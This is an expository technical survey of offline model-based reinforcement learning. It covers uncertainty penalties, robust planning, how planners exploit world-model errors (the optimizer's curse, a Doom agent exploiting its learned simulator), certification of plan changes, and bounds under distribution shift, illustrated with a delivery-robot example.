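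Leaving the data can also lead to better results. In another test, Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated animal learning to run and changed the reward so that the animal had to jump. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty. A policy that stayed within the recorded behaviour could not have scored this high. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty for training real robots.

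### Planning against the worst model that fits the log

A penalty on each step can be too cautious because it treats the errors as unrelated. Suppose the wind makes a robot 3 minutes slower in one direction and 3 minutes faster in the other, but the wind's direction is unknown. A round trip takes 40 minutes either way. A penalty of 3 minutes on each leg raises the estimate to 46 minutes, which is impossible because the wind can't blow against the robot on both legs.

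The alternative is to consider whole models. Uehara and Sun's method starts with the maximum-likelihood model and keeps every candidate whose predictions on the log are close to that model's. It scores each policy by the lowest return that any remaining model predicts, then selects the policy with the highest score. For the round trip, every remaining model predicts 40 minutes.

If the true environment is among the candidates, the regret against any covered policy is, with high probability, at most a constant times

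(1/(1 − γ))² √(C ln(M/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of records, M is the number of candidate models and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C can be either coefficient, as long as it refers to the comparison policy. If C is 100 times larger, the designer needs 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. M matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm.

Chen, Venugopal and Schneider (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, report that two lemmas behind the version that selects models by likelihood are incorrect, and they prove a replacement regret bound. The new bound depends on coverage in the same way, but part of it shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in the original. The three-line argument for pessimism doesn't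 depend on the disputed lemmas.

Checking every model is impossible for neural networks, so Chen and colleagues train a policy and a single model together in ROMBRL. They update the policy to increase its return and the model to reduce it. A constraint keeps the model's predictions close to those of the maximum-likelihood model on the logged data. Each policy update accounts for how the model will respond, which makes the training a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's reply. An earlier method, RAMBO, also trained a model against the policy, but it updated each one as if the other were fixed.

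Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL on 12 D4RL tasks, adding random noise to the simulated robots' movements with a standard deviation of 5% of each change in state. ROMBRL's average score was 77.7, compared with 70.7 for MOBILE, a strong method that uses an ensemble-based penalty, and 55.8 for RAMBO. They also tested ROMBRL on a simulator of a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for the best competitor, which uses no environment model. MOBILE's error was 155.5 and RAMBO's was 167.6.

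RAMBO's scores show that training a policy against an adversarial model does not by itself produce a good policy, and that how the policy and model are trained also matters. The noise also slightly changes the environment, so these experiments measure more than protection against policy-induced shift. The theorem assumes that training solves the worst-case problem exactly, but ROMBRL uses approximations that can at best be expected to find a local solution.

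Another approach avoids pessimism by assigning probabilities to the candidate models. Uehara and Sun analysed an algorithm that repeatedly draws a model according to its probability given the logged data and slightly improves the policy in that model. The algorithm needs no penalty, but its guarantee holds only on average over the environments that the designer initially thought possible. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also considers uncertainty about the model as a whole, and criticises earlier methods for measuring uncertainty one prediction at a time.

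### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Penalties help only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. Many methods estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between the members of an ensemble, assuming that they will agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. But the members can all make the same mistake. If five models each count closures in the driver's log, all five wrongly estimate q at 0.1, so they show no disagreement. Training each on a different random sample of the log would produce some disagreement, unless the log contained no closures. If q is 0.3, about 3% of logs of 10 crossings contain none.

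*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* cites evidence that ensemble uncertainty usually correlates strongly with prediction error outside the training data. That correlation is enough to make a penalty useful on average, but MOPO's guarantee requires the uncertainty estimate to be at least as large as the error for every state and action that a policy might reach.

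Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a systematic failure in the recurrent model behind earlier Dreamer agents, which predicts compressed codes for images. Disagreement between ensemble members indicated uncertainty well for individual steps. Over long simulated runs, however, the predictions drifted towards codes that were common in training. The ensemble members agreed there, so the estimated uncertainty fell while the predictions moved further from the real environment. Similarly, if the robot turned into an unfamiliar side street, its models might predict that it would soon be back on the main road. They would agree about the main road, so the penalty would disappear while the real robot was still in the side street.

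Ensembles have worked better with models that predict a robot's joint positions and velocities directly. Berger and colleagues argue that this success doesn't automatically carry over to models that predict image codes.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, compared disagreement between predictors with physical error in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors on top of a fixed image encoder and measured how far each prediction misplaced the block. For predictions one step ahead under familiar conditions, disagreement ranked the errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Over longer simulated runs, its ranking was close to chance. Planners and penalties depend on these longer runs because they must judge a sequence of actions before it is carried out.

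The same estimate also failed under an environment shift, when Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery. Physical error rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while the predictors' disagreement fell to 0.77 of its previous level. They traced this to the predictors' inputs. The predictors received the pusher's velocity directly and made no use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so none of them could detect the change. A more varied ensemble would therefore not solve the problem. The experiment used only three predictors, with much less training than the original model, but the original model also ignored the block's response.

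### Deciding whether to trust one prediction

An agent can ask whether the evidence supports one particular change of plan without deciding whether its model is reliable in general. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for answering this question. It first proves that an agent can't always tell from its failures whether to blame its model or the way it makes decisions.

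Their proof can be adapted to the delivery robot. Suppose a delivery counts only if it arrives within 15 minutes. The road takes 20 minutes, which is too slow. The bridge is fast enough whenever it is open, which happens with probability 1 − q. A tunnel is always fast enough, but the robot's search compares only the road and the bridge. The robot's model wrongly predicts that the bridge is always closed, so the two options look equally bad, the robot takes the road by default, and every delivery is late.

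With a perfect model, the same search would choose the bridge and succeed with probability 1 − q. The model error therefore accounts for 1 − q of the loss, and the remaining q is due to the search overlooking the tunnel. Correcting the model would solve the whole problem if the bridge is always open, but would achieve nothing if it is always closed. The robot's records look the same in both cases, because it always takes the road and arrives late.

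No number of further road trips can separate these cases. For any estimate of the model's share of the loss, some value of q makes the expected error at least one half. Checking the model's predictions for the road doesn't help either, because they are perfect in every case. The robot has to try the bridge to tell the cases apart. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, attribution was right 50.25% of the time with the original records and 100% after enough trials of the missing action.

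Their method compares a proposed change with a reference policy, such as the agent's current behaviour. Let S be the predicted gain in return. Let B be a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that gain, and let ξ allow for the limited number of simulated runs used to estimate it. The agent accepts the change only if

S − B − ξ > 0.

For the delivery robot, the reference is the road and the proposal is the bridge. With the cautious driver's log, S is 5 minutes and B is 14.5 minutes. The robot can calculate the average times exactly, so ξ is 0, and it rejects the change. With a log of 1,000 crossings and 100 closures, B is about 1 minute, so the robot accepts the change. A rejection doesn't mean the change would be harmful. When the predicted gain is larger than ξ but B is too large, as with the first log, the method has the agent collect evidence about how the two options compare.

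An agent that keeps revising its plan can also apply the rule at every step, taking the reference action whenever the margin isn't positive. If the bounds hold in every state, the agent's expected return is at least that of the reference policy, but its regret against the best policy may still be large.

Certifying a small gain takes many trials. Suppose the reference succeeds half the time, and the proposed action succeeds with probability either 0.5 + m or 0.5 − m. To accept the better action at least 95% of the time and the worse one at most 5% of the time, any test needs at least 0.166/m² trials. That is 17 when m is 0.1 and 1,657 when m is 0.01, so a gain a tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many trials. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this inverse-square rule in simulations, measuring an exponent of 2.014.

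An agent can run fewer trials by reusing evidence. In a small simulated world, one test of every state and action took 664 trials and supported 200 later comparisons. Separate tests for each comparison would have taken 350,400 trials. This reduction depends on a stable environment with few enough states to test them all. In another set of small simulated worlds, accepting every change with a positive predicted gain led to harmful changes in 5.10% of cases. The rule reduced this to 0.30%.

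Zhu and colleagues also applied the rule to language models that call software tools. The agent wrote a tool call. A separate language model, acting as the world model, proposed a revised call and predicted its consequences, and the rule chose between the two calls. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over the benchmarks BFCL v4, API-Bank and NexusRaven.

| When the agent uses the revised call | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
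|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.46 | 73.95 |
| Always | 50.81 | 50.66 |
| If the world model's repeated outputs agree | 80.05 | 80.96 |
| If the predicted gain is positive | 84.57 | 85.76 |
| If the predicted gain exceeds B + ξ | 91.62 | 92.03 |

Always trusting the world model was worse than ignoring it, although many of its revisions were useful. Most of the improvement over the agent alone came from requiring a positive predicted gain. The two error terms added 7 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen. With the full rule, both small models did better than the 84.61% that the much stronger GPT-6 Astra scored without a world model.

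These experiments obtained B from calibration data, which are past requests whose true gain the evaluator knows. A separately designed score first estimates the model's error on each request. The method then subtracts this estimate from the real error on each calibration request, and adds one of the largest differences to the estimate for each new request. With 99 calibration requests and a permitted failure rate of 5%, it adds the 95th smallest difference. If the new request is like the calibration requests, its own difference is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it exceeds the 95th smallest with a probability of at most 5%.

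This argument requires exchangeability, meaning the calibration requests and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The tool-use experiments used 20% of each benchmark's requests for calibration and the other 80% for testing, so the two groups were alike. An agent in use may receive different requests. Changing the agent, the world model or the way it proposes revisions also changes the population, so the old calibration may no longer apply.

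Even with exchangeable data, the 5% applies to all requests, including those where the agent rejects the change. If the agent accepts only 10% of proposals, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful without breaking the guarantee. The sampling error ξ has its own chance of failure, which adds to the 5%.

A certificate based on one policy's data can extend to another policy if the two behave similarly. If they choose different actions at most 1% of the time in every state, their distributions of situations and actions at the 20th step differ by at most 0.2 in total variation. The designer can instead use the coverage ratio. If no situation-action pair occurs more than C times as often under the new policy as under the verified one, the error bound grows by a factor of at most C. The coverage ratio gives no bound on the error for the bridge if the robot's verification data contain only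 road trips.

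## Does planning seek out the model's mistakes?

A planner chooses which situations the agent will visit by comparing the model's predictions, which contain errors. A plan can get the best score because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Keeping only the highest-scoring plans therefore favours those the model overestimates, even when the model's errors average zero over all the candidates.

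### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among many routes that all take exactly 20 minutes. Its forecast for each route has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The forecast for any route chosen in advance is right on average, but the robot picks the route with the shortest forecast. With three routes, the shortest forecast averages 17.5 minutes, though the trip still takes 20. With 100 routes it averages 12.5 minutes, and with 1,000 about 10.3.

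Decision theorists use "expected disappointment" for the average amount by which the chosen option's predicted value exceeds its actual value. This gap tends to be positive, which is called the optimizer's curse. With normally distributed errors and a large number N of equally good options, the gap grows slowly but without limit, at roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations of the error. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) connects the curse to auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most, and warns that high accuracy on the training data doesn't prevent it.

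The robot's route takes longer than predicted, but its regret is zero because no other route was faster. Regret appears when the model predicts some options better than others. Suppose the road takes 20 minutes and the model predicts this exactly, while every unfamiliar route takes 25 minutes and has the same forecast errors as before. Each unfamiliar route has a 4.8% chance of being forecast at under 20 minutes. The chance that at least one looks faster than the road is 39% with 10 such routes and 99% with 100. The robot's average regret against the road rises from 0.24 minutes with one unfamiliar route to 1.9 with 10 and 5.0 with 100, although the model is no less accurate about any single route.

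The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated the effect for three options in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*. When all three are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% to 92% across the same three cases.

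A designer who knows how much the true times of routes vary can correct the forecasts. Suppose unfamiliar routes average 25 minutes, their true times have a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Most of the variation in the forecasts is then error. By Bayes' rule, the corrected forecast is only 1²/(1² + 3²), or a tenth, as far from 25 as the original. A forecast of 19 minutes becomes 24.4, so the robot takes the road. Pessimistic penalties have a similar effect, and the designer can use them without knowing how long a typical route takes.

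Errors can also be much less regular than a normal distribution would produce. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) worked out the worst case when a designer knows only the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates. With 256 candidates and a standard deviation of 3 minutes, one forecast could be 3 × √255, or about 48 minutes, too short while the other 255 are each off by only 0.2 minutes. A planner that picks the candidate with the best score would choose the one with the 48-minute error. Bakshi and Bose also proved that if the errors can vary as much as the scores do, no way of selecting candidates is guaranteed to beat picking one at random. The equal 20-minute routes are an example, since all the variation in their forecasts is error.

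### Agents that exploited their own models

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom, in a level where monsters throw fireballs. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It could also make fireballs disappear as they formed, but neither trick worked in the real game.

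Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the simulator more random, using a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but 193 in the game, where a random policy survived for 210. At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the game. Too much randomness also hurt, and at 1.30 survival in the game fell to 753 steps. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so no agent could have learned to dodge there, and the poor result in the game isn't purely a selection effect.

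Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) named the problem planner overfitting in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an agent's adversarial attack on its own model in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They trained a model on about 500,000 steps of a simulated chemical reactor and searched for valve settings that would quickly raise production. The plan they found changed the valves abruptly. The model's predictions were far from what the simulated reactor then did, and the pressure exceeded its limit.

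How much the planners exploited the model's errors depended on the optimiser and on how many numbers they had to choose at each step. Swinging up a pole on a cart takes one number per step, and the planners stayed close to the recorded data. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, takes six, and its true return could fall during planning while predicted return stayed high. This effect was weaker with the sampling-based cross-entropy method (CEM) than with a gradient method, which uses the model's slope to adjust actions towards higher predicted return.

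Boney and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising plans that looked unlike past experience. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded trajectories and used the size of its corrections as the penalty. In tests with well-trained half-cheetah models, the gradient method failed completely without the penalty and achieved an average return of 12,796 with it. CEM's average rose from 10,955 to 12,967, although returns varied by about 3,000 both with and without the penalty. When they used the penalty throughout training, the half-cheetah stopped improving after about ten episodes, which they attributed partly to a lack of exploration.

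Planning with gradients doesn't always exploit a model's errors more than planning by sampling. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated navigation task. With plans of 10 steps, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19. The planners' overestimates also differed little for longer plans, and a hybrid of gradient-based planning and sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone.

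### Executing the plan after every iteration

Most tests of world models report whether the agent eventually succeeds, often after it has replanned several times. This can hide a search that finds a good plan and then abandons it. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) therefore executed the current plan after every iteration of a single search, starting from the same initial state each time.

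Tian and colleagues used three published models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which predict compressed codes for images. A plan's predicted cost is the distance between its predicted final code and the code of a goal image. They calculated the true cost in the same way, but from the image that the simulator reached. In each of 30 iterations, CEM sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and centred its next samples on their average. That average was also the plan.

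Tian and colleagues tested DINO-WM with CEM on the Wall task, in which an agent has to pass through a door into another room. The success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and, when they extended the search, to 0.28 after 60. Over the first 30 iterations, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after the 11th. At least one of those iterations produced a successful plan for 122 of the problems, but the plan from the 30th failed on 64 of these. In every case where the researchers could compare the failed plan with an earlier successful one, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost.

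To see what the search was selecting for, they executed 50 candidates from a single iteration. At iteration 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, and the rest was model error. By then, the search was in a similar position to the robot choosing among equal routes.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages all the sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with better scores. Of the problems solved at some iteration, the second column of the table shows the share on which the final plan failed. The table also shows the effect of a repair they call the round-trip check.

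| Model, task and planner | Solved problems lost | Final success | Final success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
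| LeWM, Push-T, CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T, CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, so a long search doesn't always lead to bad plans. The task made a large difference. With CEM, DINO-WM lost half of its solved problems on Wall but none on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block.

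The percentage of lost problems can exaggerate the decline, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of 30 plans happened to work. With LeWM and CEM on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems counted as solved, but the success rate fell only from 0.68 at its peak to 0.64. On Wall, the success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.39, which is much clearer evidence that further search made the plans worse.

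### Why the predictions don't reveal a bad plan

An obvious safeguard is to reject plans whose predictions look suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for doing this on problems that CEM had already solved. They measured how often each score ranked a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance between the predicted final code and the nearest training example was slightly below 0.5 on both tasks. The best of the other scores based on predictions reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

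The search had selected plans because their predicted endings looked like the goal. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image is. Berger and colleagues found a drift towards familiar codes in Dreamer's model, and this drift hides errors in a similar way.

The planned actions gave slightly more information. On Wall, the share of actions outside the range of the training data scored 0.63 at separating failing plans from successful ones. On Cube, only 3% of actions were outside the range, and the same measure scored 0.56. Most of the bad Cube plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

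### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check compares the planned actions with the model's own predictions. A small network, the inverse-dynamics model, learns from recorded data which action leads from one image code to the next. During planning, it estimates the action between two consecutive predicted codes. If the estimate differs from the action in the plan, the planner adds a penalty. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already used this idea and reported improvements with four world models.

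Tian and colleagues changed the network's output from the individual actions to their sum. Their three models predict one code for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place. Suppose a robot moves 4, 0, 4, 0 and 2 metres along a line. It ends 10 metres away, just as it would after five moves of 2 metres. A network that sees only the two endpoints can't recover the individual moves, and its best estimate is about 2 metres for each. Comparing the moves one by one gives a squared error of 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 16, although nothing is wrong with the plan. Comparing the sums gives 10 − 10 = 0.

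The recorded data showed the same limit. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sums, but a network trained to recover individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

For each candidate, the planner adds λr to the predicted cost, where r is the average squared difference between the planned sums and the ones read back. The weight λ rescales r so that it varies about as much as the predicted cost, times a constant that the designer chooses. A good plan then beats a bad one if

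λ(r_bad − r_good) > c_good − c_bad,

where c is the predicted cost. The bad plan has to be less consistent with its own prediction, by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference for it. The check therefore doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to shift the ranking.

On Wall with DINO-WM and CEM, the check raised final success from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 10%. Comparing actions one by one raised success to only 0.64. The check increased planning time by 0.2% on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. Tian and colleagues chose the constant in the weight separately for each task, using about 50 other problems whose outcomes they could measure.

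They traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The model therefore underestimated how far actions move the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 0.82 without any check. The largest losses in the study therefore involve a systematic error that better data could remove. This error doesn't explain the losses on Cube and Reacher.

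The check helped little on Reacher, where success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. The planner there controls an arm through the torques at its joints, and five torques don't simply add up to a change in position. The check also brought no significant gain in the six combinations that had lost few problems, and JEPA-WM's success on Push-T fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues recommend leaving such planners unchanged.

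A plan can also pass the check and still fail, because agreement with the model's prediction doesn't make the prediction true. When the search on Wall ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65, which was still far better than the 0.28 without it.

### Limiting the search

Tian and colleagues compared the check with simpler remedies. Clipping, which keeps every sampled action within the range of the training data, raised the success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube from 0.64 to 0.61 and on TwoRoom from 0.77 to 0.70. Stopping the search at an iteration chosen on other problems gave 0.56 on Wall, and an ensemble of five models with a penalty for disagreement gave 0.61. Sampling three times as many candidates did not significantly improve success.

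The same problem arises when the reward is learned. Bakshi and Bose trained reward predictors on people's choices between pairs of recorded clips, then planned with MPPI in the true simulator, so the transitions contained no model error. Harder search, which puts more weight on the highest-scoring action sequences, reduced true return by up to 76%, even though the predictors still matched 75% to 97% of held-out choices. In a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer, copying the recorded behaviour succeeded in 10 of 10 runs, but with a reward predictor trained on 300 human-labelled pairs, all but the weakest search settings failed in all 20 runs.

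Their analysis shows when search begins to hurt. As the planner puts more weight on the plans with the highest predicted returns, the average true return of the plans it favours rises only while predicted and true returns are positively correlated among those plans. Accuracy on held-out clips doesn't measure this correlation, because those clips don't come from the plans the planner favours.

Bakshi and Bose therefore had an evaluator rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates and used the results to limit the search. On two robot-arm tasks, the limited planner earned 86% to 94% of the return from copying the recorded behaviour, so the robot would have done better without searching. This limit was still the safest remedy they tested. Labelling more of the planner's own trajectories helped most.

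### Short rollouts and frequent replanning

A rollout is a simulated run of the model, and keeping it short gives errors less time to build up. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained policies on short rollouts that branched from real recorded states. According to the survey *World Models*, their rollouts were one step long at first and gradually lengthened to as many as 25 steps.

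*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives an error bound that grows quadratically with rollout length, as in the simulation lemma. Under this bound, one rollout of 100 steps contributes 100² = 10,000 units of error, while 20 rollouts of five steps contribute 20 × 5² = 500, although both provide 100 steps of simulated experience. But a five-step rollout can't show consequences that appear later, so the agent needs another way to estimate them.

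Better models can make longer rollouts usable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) used an ensemble of 100 models and a standard technique that keeps a network's internal signals on a stable scale. It reports that the usual ensemble of five is too small for long rollouts.

Replanning corrects the agent's starting point with each new observation, but the next search still uses the same faulty model. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that an agent using five-step rollouts succeeded in 23% of episodes without observing the results of its actions, and in only 30% when it observed and replanned after every step. Extending the rollouts to 30 steps, without new observations, raised success to 36%, because five steps were too few to plan towards a distant goal. Boney and colleagues found that replanning can increase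 exploitation of the model's errors if each search continues from the previous plan, since the searches then act as one longer search.

In other tasks, replanning repairs most failures. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for DINO-WM and a related model on Wall and PointMaze, 179 of 600 episodes had failed after one round of planning but only 33 after three. On Push-T, the related model's failures fell only from 23 to 19 of 150. Tian and colleagues also found that replanning hid the problem on Wall, where success after two plans was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. The standard settings for this test stop each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. On Cube, even with replanning, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81.

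Some failures occur because the search misses a good plan, and changing how it searches can prevent them. CEM normally samples the five actions in a block independently, so they tend to cancel out and rarely produce a large movement. Yin and colleagues sampled one action per block and repeated it five times. With the same models and number of simulated runs, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes.

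The same change hurt a planner that executes its single best-scoring candidate. On Push-T, its successes fell from 52 to 34 out of 96 tasks. In a closer look at 24 of these tasks, 35.4% of its planned movements fell outside the range of the training data, and the median true cost was four times the predicted cost. CEM executes the average of its best candidates, which pulls extreme plans towards the middle. With repeated actions, only 0.7% of its movements fell outside the training range, and its predicted and true costs were nearly equal.

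## What guarantee survives a change in the environment?

Better data or a better search can fix most of the failures described so far, because the environment stays the same in them. If the environment changes after training, even a perfect model of the old environment will make wrong predictions about the new one.

### Learning error plus shift

Write P for the transition probabilities of the old environment, P′ for those of the new one and P̂ for those of the learned model. Total variation (TV) distance obeys the same rule as distance on a map, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For every state and action, therefore,

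TV(P̂, P′) ≤ TV(P̂, P) + TV(P, P′).

The first term on the right is the learning error, and the second is the shift, which is how much the environment has changed. More data from the old environment reduces only the learning error.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 10. Suppose also that the model predicts rewards perfectly, its learning error is 0.001 and the shift is 0.05. Its TV error in the new environment is then at most 0.051, and the tight version of the simulation lemma limits the value error of any policy to 10 − 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.949), or about 3.15. A perfect model of the old environment would lower this bound only to about 3.10.

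The table shows how little the extra data buys. Cutting the learning error tenfold typically takes about 100 times as much data.

| Learning error (TV) | Relative amount of data | Bound with no shift | Bound with a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.83 | 3.51 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.09 | 3.15 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 3.11 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0 | 3.10 |

The triangle inequality also implies that the error in the new environment is at least the shift minus the learning error, which is 0.049 in the example, so the problem isn't just a loose upper bound. A model's new error can be smaller than the shift only if the model was already wrong about the old environment and happened to be wrong in the direction of the change. For example, if the bridge's closure probability q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a robot that had overestimated the old value at 0.25 will take the right route.

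Pessimism about a log doesn't help either, because it accounts only for uncertainty about the environment that produced the log. The pessimistic robot took the road with a log of 10 crossings but took the bridge with a log of 1,000, when its penalised estimate for the bridge was about 16 minutes. After the repairs begin, the robot with more data loses 5 minutes per trip and the one with less data loses nothing. How far q might move can't be estimated from the log, but a designer who knew from another source that it could move by up to 0.2 could add another 50 × 0.2 = 10 minutes to the penalty, which would send both robots to the road.

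Old data can also slow the recovery. If the robot adds each new crossing to its log of 1,000, its estimate of q reaches 0.2 only after about 1,000 more crossings, with a total regret of 5,000 minutes relative to the road. If it keeps only the latest 100 crossings, it needs about 50 new ones. Keeping only the latest 10 is faster, but then chance can mislead the robot. Even if q stays at 0.1, about 7% of runs of 10 crossings contain three or more closures. After such a run, the robot switches to the road and learns nothing more about the bridge.

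### Which part of the environment has changed?

A designer who knows what kind of change to expect can sometimes do better. Statisticians separate the inputs a predictor receives from the labels it has to predict. For the robot, the input could be the morning's weather and the label could be whether the bridge is closed.

Suppose the bridge closes on 5% of clear days and 30% of foggy ones, and fog comes on 20% of days, so q is 0.1 overall. In a season with fog on 80% of days, q rises to 0.25. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input doesn't. A model that stores only the average closure rate is now wrong, but one that stores the rate for each kind of weather is still exact. Policy-induced shift has the same structure, with states and actions as inputs and next states as labels.

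In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label doesn't. Suppose the robot can see whether traffic is queuing near the bridge, which happens on 60% of days when the bridge is closed and 30% of days when it is open. When q is 0.1, a queue means an 18% chance that the bridge is closed, so the robot should still cross. When q is 0.3, a queue means a 46% chance, so the robot should take the road. The robot can detect this change without going near the bridge, because the share of days with a queue rises from 33% to 39%.

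A change in dynamics is a change in the probability of the label given the input. Suppose repairs raise the closure rate to 25% on clear days and 50% on foggy ones, while the mix of weather stays the same. Then q becomes 0.3. The weather record looks the same, although the road is now the better route in both kinds of weather.

The robot can't always tell these cases apart. Queues would also form on 39% of days if q were still 0.1 but traffic had grown, so that queues formed on about 37% of open days. The chance of closure given a queue would then be only 15%, and the robot should cross. The share of days with a queue is exactly the same under both explanations, but the better route is different.

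### What deployment data without labels can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, bounded the error of a rule that someone trains in one setting, the source S, and uses in another, the target T. Their bound covers yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the bridge is closed. For any rule h in the class H that the learner considers, and leaving out sampling error,

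ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of cases that h gets wrong in the source and in the target. The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single rule in H achieves.

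To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at a rate at most ½d higher in the target than in the source, and in the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus the source and target errors of h*, which sum to λ.

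A designer can estimate the first term from labelled training data and the second from unlabelled data, but estimating λ requires labels from the target. To see why this matters in the two seasons, let H contain four rules: always predict "open", always predict "closed", predict "closed" only in fog, and predict "closed" only in clear weather. "Always open" is wrong on 10% of days in the original season.

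| Change | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fog, same closure rates | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Repairs, same weather | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A change in the weather alone makes the measurable distance large, while a change in the bridge alone leaves it at zero. In the foggy season, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information, even though a model that uses the weather needs no correction.

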